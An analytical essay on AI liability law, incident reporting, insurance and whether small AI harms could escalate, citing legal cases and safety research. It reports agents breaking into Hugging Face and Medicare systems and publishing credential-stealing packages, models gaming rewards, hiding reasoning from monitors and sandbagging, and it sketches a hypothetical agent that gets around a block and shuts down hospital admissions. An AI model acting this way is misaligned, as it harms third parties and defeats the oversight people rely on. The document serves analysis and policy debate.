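Defamation cases are moving ahead under ordinary law. In July, a Delaware judge let the conservative activist Robby Starbuck sue Google over its old chatbot, Bard, which he says falsely accused him of sexual assault. Claims Journal (2026) reports that he also accuses Google of deliberately building in a bias against him, and that his evidence for this came from the chatbot itself. The judge would not rule out the claim of deliberate bias before seeing more evidence, but a chatbot that makes false accusations may also give false explanations for them.

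In a preliminary ruling, a German court held Google liable for AI summaries that falsely linked two publishers to scams. Google had not corrected the summaries after the publishers complained (Belanger, 2026, *Nobody needs AI to search the Internet*).

In August, a federal appeals court on the West Coast held in a social media case that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Mike Masnick argues in Techdirt that the law's main value was getting weak cases dismissed early. If he is right, the ruling could expose AI companies to higher legal costs and more pressure to settle, even where Section 230 applies.

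### What changes in Europe

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, settles some questions American courts are still debating. Software counts as a product, including AI software used over the internet. Users and third parties can both claim, and companies can't use their terms of service to exclude liability. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data.

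If the cyclist lived in Germany, she would still have to prove a defect, her injury and the link between them, but she would have more help. Once she had made a plausible case, the court could order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer refused, the court would have to presume that the chatbot was defective. It would also have to presume a defect or a causal link if she showed that it was likely but technical complexity made it excessively difficult to prove. The developer could then try to disprove what the court had presumed.

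The directive applies only to products that reach the market after 9 December, so a chatbot launched last summer may stay under the 1985 rules unless an update changes it substantially. The directive also excludes purely financial losses, so a man who loses his pension to bad advice, or a firm that loses customers to a false accusation, still depends on national law. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability that could have made some of those claims easier to prove.

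It is also unclear how the directive treats bad advice. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice and injured her foot. The court held, under the old rules, that the mistake did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could argue that its chatbot's answer is like that column. The victim could reply that the software is the product and generated the answer.

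Under the directive, a court must presume a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the harm in question. The EU's AI Act sets such rules for high-risk systems, but an amendment in force since July has postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and lending, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products such as medical devices. Until those dates, victims can't use a breach of these rules to trigger the presumption.

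### Incidents that nobody has to report

People can't sue over a breach they never hear about, and reporting laws often don't cover breaches that injure nobody. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report "serious incidents" to the EU's AI Office. The definition covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that "property" seems to mean physical objects, so the Hugging Face breach might not qualify.

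The Commission's non-binding guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches to the list. It is also uncertain whether the Act covers a model that a company uses only internally, like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI reported that breach but not an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office about the Medicare break-in.

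California's reporting law, SB 53, has even higher thresholds. Loss of control over a model, or theft of the model, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A third category requires at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The law applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and more efficient training may soon produce highly capable models below that threshold.

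After the Hugging Face breach, an executive order told California officials to recommend changes to the law. The Institute for Law & AI has proposed its own amendments, which are not yet a bill:

| Event | AI Act | SB 53 now | SB 53 with the proposed changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent breaks into a company's servers, with no physical harm | Unclear, but the guidelines suggest yes | Often not reportable | Reportable |
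| Thieves copy an unreleased model, with no physical harm | Unclear, but the guidelines suggest yes | Not reportable | Reportable |
| A chatbot contributes to one user's suicide | Probably reportable | Probably not reportable | Probably not reportable |

The last row is an inference from the wording of the laws and the proposal. The institute also wants developers to report near misses and keep evidence for five years, and it wants the state to have the power to investigate. These changes would help officials more than victims, because the public would see only anonymised findings.

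An organisation that does learn of a break-in may still struggle to use hacking law. In Techdirt, Masnick describes another August ruling, in which the same appeals court held that a person, not an AI agent, does the "accessing" under the federal hacking statute. In the OpenAI cases, nobody told the agents to break in, so it is hard to say which person did the accessing. The institute recommends extending the statute to developers and deployers who recklessly allow their agents to gain unauthorised access.

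### When the insurer won't pay

Someone who wins in court will collect little if the defendant has no money. Many existing business insurance policies cover harm involving AI, but Wolff reports that some insurers have begun to exclude it. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

Suppose the cyclist wins a judgment against the pharmacy for her remaining $300,000, but the pharmacy has only $120,000 in assets and an insurance policy that excludes harm caused by AI. She can collect at most $120,000 from the pharmacy, and less if it has other debts. To win, she has to prove that the chatbot's answer caused the crash, but that proof also lets the insurer refuse to pay. She may be able to collect the rest from the developer if a court finds that it shares the blame.

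Even the largest AI companies can't buy all the insurance they want. According to Wolff, the Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had been unable to get enough insurance for the claims it might face. Some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims instead, which would protect victims only while the money lasted. New insurance policies for AI exist, but most cover a narrow range of risks.

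### Should liability be stricter?

Supporters of strict liability often cite a 1944 case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle. The California judge Roger Traynor argued that manufacturers can guard against dangers that customers can't, and can insure against injuries whose cost might ruin one person. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* applies his argument to social media. The argument fits chatbots at least as well, since a developer can test a model thousands of times before anyone uses it.

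Stricter liability also gives companies a reason to prevent harm. Suppose a developer could spend $2 million on a fix that would prevent ten injuries costing $400,000 each. The fix is worth making because it would prevent $4 million in harm. But if only three in ten victims can prove their claims, the developer expects to pay $1.2 million in compensation and saves money by not making the fix.

The case against strict liability is that a company pays for the harm its product causes but collects only part of the benefit. If a free health chatbot prevents 50 injuries a year and causes 10, strict liability could lead its maker to withdraw it, and there would be 40 more injuries a year. Smaller companies might leave the market first, because they find it harder to buy insurance or survive one large verdict. Wolff warns that lawsuits could bankrupt many companies if they can't share the risk. Rinkerman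 adds that some people may think different liability rules in each American state slow AI development.

Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different people. The worry about losing useful tools is strongest when a user asks for free advice and can weigh a clear warning. It is weaker when the victim is a third party, who gets little or nothing from the tool and can't avoid the risk by declining to use it. A reasonable compromise would be strict liability for physical injuries to third parties, while users would still have to prove negligence. The cyclist then wouldn't have to prove that anyone was careless, but she would still need the driver's chat logs.

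## Could today's small harms grow into large ones?

They could, but nobody can put a trustworthy probability on it. The argument that they will grow has four premises:

1. Developers still train models in ways that can reward cheating.
2. Models are becoming more capable, so one that cheats can do more damage.
3. More people and institutions use them, and give them access to more.
4. People's ability to detect bad behaviour is falling behind.

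There is evidence for all four, though it is stronger for some than others. Even together they don't guarantee a disaster, because harm grows only if defences improve more slowly than the dangers do. Much of the disagreement is about whether defences will keep up.

### Do the premises hold?

Training still gives models an incentive to cheat. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that as models improve through reinforcement learning, they also get better at gaming their rewards, and may bypass safety guardrails if that brings a higher score. The report draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates.

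Developers can offset some of this pressure. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of test requests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence about misuse but weak evidence about misalignment, because the tests measure how a model responds to people seeking forbidden help, not whether it cheats without being asked.

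The evidence on capability is the strongest. In December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported on a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which the institute had built without any deliberate way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
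|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute had spent five months on the network. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

The test made the models' task easier in several ways. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. An ordinary ChatGPT user therefore couldn't count on repeating the result against a real company. But many of the agents in the 2026 break-ins also lacked cyber safeguards.

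People are giving AI agents more access by letting them shop and send messages on their behalf. Less restricted models also catch up quickly with the best ones. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* says publicly available capabilities trail the most advanced ones by a few months at most. This includes the capabilities of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's monitoring.

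Access to the strongest models could narrow. Mills reports that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their most powerful unreleased models. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. The sources are unnamed and there is no count of how many colleagues agree with them, but they know about models that outsiders can't test.

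OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. It also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The Medicare and Hugging Face break-ins support that claim.

Detection depends heavily on reading what models write as they reason. Mills's sources say the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a cover story for the people monitoring them. Those accounts are hard to check, but OpenAI has admitted that its monitors mostly missed GPT-6 Astra's covert underperformance.

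### How an agent could shut down a hospital

Imagine a developer asks an agent to compare waiting times at 50 hospitals. One hospital's website blocks the request, so the agent looks for another way in and finds a flaw in the server. It uses the flaw to reach an internal database, where it changes a setting to make its search run faster. The change stops admissions, which rely on the same database. Staff go back to paper, ambulances take patients elsewhere, and a woman having a stroke reaches a doctor 40 minutes late.

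OpenAI's agents have already got around blocks and changed an organisation's internal systems, but in the known cases they did not shut down a hospital. Human attackers have shown how expensive such disruption can be. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) cites a cost of £92 million for the WannaCry attack on Britain's National Health Service.

A similar intrusion at a bank could stop wages and rent payments. At a utility, an agent would also have to deal with the systems that control physical machinery. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* describes an Anthropic model completing a simulation of such a system, called Cooling Tower, in three of ten tries. No earlier model had completed it, though success in a simulation may not carry over to a working power station.

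### The PHP flaws

One weakness can interrupt many services at once if they share the same software. PHP is a programming language used on web servers for tasks such as processing a form or fetching a record. The Straits Times' *What is PHP and why did it take government websites offline?* (2026) reports that nearly 70% of identifiable websites use it. On 21 October 2026, PHP's developers announced fixes for two critical flaws that could let an attacker run commands on a server without a password.

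Many organisations took their services offline until they could install the fixes. In the Netherlands these included DigiD, the login for government services, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *PHP security flaws force a global reckoning over website shutdowns* (2026). Evertiq's *Websites taken offline worldwide as operators rush to patch PHP flaws* (2026) lists other affected organisations, including banks, airlines and railways, in countries from Japan to Finland. Someone trying to file a form that day could lose access because of flaws in a programming language she had never heard of. Her government might not have chosen to use PHP either, since many products that organisations buy contain it.

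The shutdowns were precautions and don't show that anyone had hacked those services. Attempts to exploit the flaws soon numbered in the millions, but SC Media UK reported on 26 October that there had been no known mass exploitation.

The PHP security flaws that led governments across Europe to take sites offline were in ordinary software, so this was not an AI safety failure. Researchers found the flaws using AI tools, which helped the defenders, but AI also made a slow response riskier. Stanciuc (2026), in *Governments across Europe take sites offline over PHP security flaws*, quotes a researcher's warning that with AI, "exploitation may happen instantly, on a large scale". Correlated errors in AI models could spread harm in the same way, but the PHP flaws were at least known and had a fix to install.

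### Handing over decisions

Large harm could also happen without a break-in. Suppose a city's benefits office starts using AI to draft its decisions, and 40 caseworkers approve them. They agree with nearly all the drafts, so the city keeps only five caseworkers. If the office makes 2,000 decisions a day, each caseworker must check 400 in an eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds for each. A few years later, no caseworker has ever decided a difficult case unaided. If the system then starts wrongly refusing people, the city can't easily switch it off, because the staff can't make the payments without it.

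*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that something like this could happen to whole societies. It calls an institution or AI system "aligned" to the extent that it satisfies what people want. In the paper's account, economies, cultures and states are fairly well aligned today because people steer them explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human labour and thought, which gives them an implicit reason to keep people fed, educated and reasonably content.

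AI could weaken people's influence over companies and governments. A company that insists on careful human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't. As AI replaces workers, people have less money to spend and less power to strike, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that gain from the change can use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion, so each loss of influence makes the next one harder to resist.

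Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people may stay comfortable while losing their say over the economy. In "absolute disempowerment", they struggle to afford basics such as land and energy because AI systems outbid them. The second could end in human extinction. They argue that aligning each AI system with its designer's intentions would not be enough to prevent it, and that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

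The mechanism is believable at the scale of a benefits office but much less certain at the scale of a civilisation. The argument holds only if competition defeats nearly every attempt to keep people in charge. Societies do protect some human roles even when that is less efficient, and a country that uses juries could keep them even if a machine reached verdicts faster. It is harder to say whether that country would also keep human loan officers.

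### Small harms that weaken the whole

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) compares two ways AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. In the "decisive" version, a superintelligent system causes a sudden catastrophe. In the "accumulative" version, smaller disruptions build up, "gradually weakening systemic resilience until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

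Her illustration is set in 2040. Fake videos have polluted public debate, household devices are insecure, surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. A healthier society might have survived it, but here the blackouts crash already unstable markets, and people riot instead of cooperating because they no longer believe official information. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

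One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, as the spread and economic effects of COVID-19 showed. This only partly answers the objection, because the pandemic showed how fast a crisis can spread but not that the world can't recover from one. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She replies that the complexity is a reason to monitor them, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system.

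Bales reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. He adds that AI could have fewer accidents than people do and still cause more harm if it runs connected systems that fail together. He aims only to show that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to study, and he deliberately leaves out most of AI's benefits.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh's account and that of Kulveit and colleagues for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption. This assumption is a particular problem for a story about collapse, because data centres need electricity, spare parts and customers who can pay. If the institutions around AI started to fail, AI progress might stall too.

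### The case for AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that a new AI ability has little effect until companies turn it into products and organisations change how they work. This process is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. They examined about 50 uses of software to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as their risk of committing a crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

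A tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its predictions relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which made it look better at predicting sepsis than it was. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to be cautious and make them test the next product more thoroughly.

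Narayanan and Kapoor think the same process would stop most misaligned systems early. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible tried to steal them, its owner would shut it down long before anyone let it run a factory. Institutions also learn from accidents. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading is thought to have played a part, regulators introduced new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically.

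Self-driving cars are their best example. Waymo expanded cautiously and became the leader in safety, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. Fortune reported in November 2026 that, in Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Many of those who benefit are pedestrians and other drivers, who never chose to use the technology.

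The same month, several Waymo cars drove into a closed construction area on a freeway. Waymo said nobody was hurt, but California still barred its cars from freeways, and the company paused driverless freeway rides across the country.

Narayanan and Kapoor propose defences that work against both malicious people and misaligned agents, so that safety doesn't depend on every model behaving well. They would give each system only the access it needs, make its actions reversible and strengthen the targets it might attack. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could settle the question. They take the slower harms Kasirzadeh describes more seriously, but think those are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

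In their later essay on government intervention, they accept that AI will put poorly defended schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk, and that governments have done too little about it. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) calls resilience the most neglected defence.

### Do failures shrink as models improve?

Some AI systems are getting safer. GPT-6 Astra refuses far more hacking requests than its predecessor did, and Waymo's cars now crash less often than human drivers do. But the total harm can still grow if use rises faster than the failure rate falls, or if agents take on bigger jobs and each failure does more damage.

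Greater capability can also make a model's tendency to cheat more dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that agents trained by reinforcement learning to pursue a single goal over a long period would be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in the real world. The agents that took full control of a Hugging Face server are evidence against that prediction. A weaker model with the same tendency would have failed before it gained control of the server.

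### Will institutions adapt in time?

Waymo and the PHP flaws suggest that people can keep small harms from growing when the problem is visible and somebody is clearly responsible for fixing it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves cite social media as a case that went worse. Researchers still disagree about how much harm its algorithms do, and regulators have been slow to act.

People would notice a hospital shutdown and demand a repair, much as they would after a car crash. The gradual loss of skilled caseworkers, or of people's willingness to apologise after talking to a flattering chatbot, is more like the slow harms of social media. So the normal-technology argument is more convincing about sudden accidents than about gradual losses.

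Another weakness is that slow adoption protects a hospital from AI it might buy, but not from an agent someone else is running. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this about human attackers, who don't have to wait for an organisation to adopt AI. The Medicare break-in showed that the same is true of a misaligned agent.

### Do near misses predict disasters?

A near miss is a useful warning when only luck prevented a disaster. The Medicare portal held aggregate statistics, but if the same agent had found the same kind of flaw in a server full of patient records, it might have taken those. Other near misses, such as a chatbot inventing a restaurant, are much weaker evidence that AI could cause a disaster like a power grid shutdown.

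The absence of disasters so far is weak evidence of safety. Suppose one agent run in 100 million would cause a catastrophe. A developer who reviewed 100,000 runs would have only a 0.1% chance of finding one, but at a million runs a day, the world could expect a catastrophe about every 100 days. Near misses are more common, so they can reveal a dangerous pattern much earlier.

A drop in near misses can be misleading. If a developer fixes the fault behind a near miss and similar events stop, the fix may have worked, or the agents may have become better at hiding what they do. Independent records, such as the server logs of organisations whose systems the agents reach, could help determine which happened.
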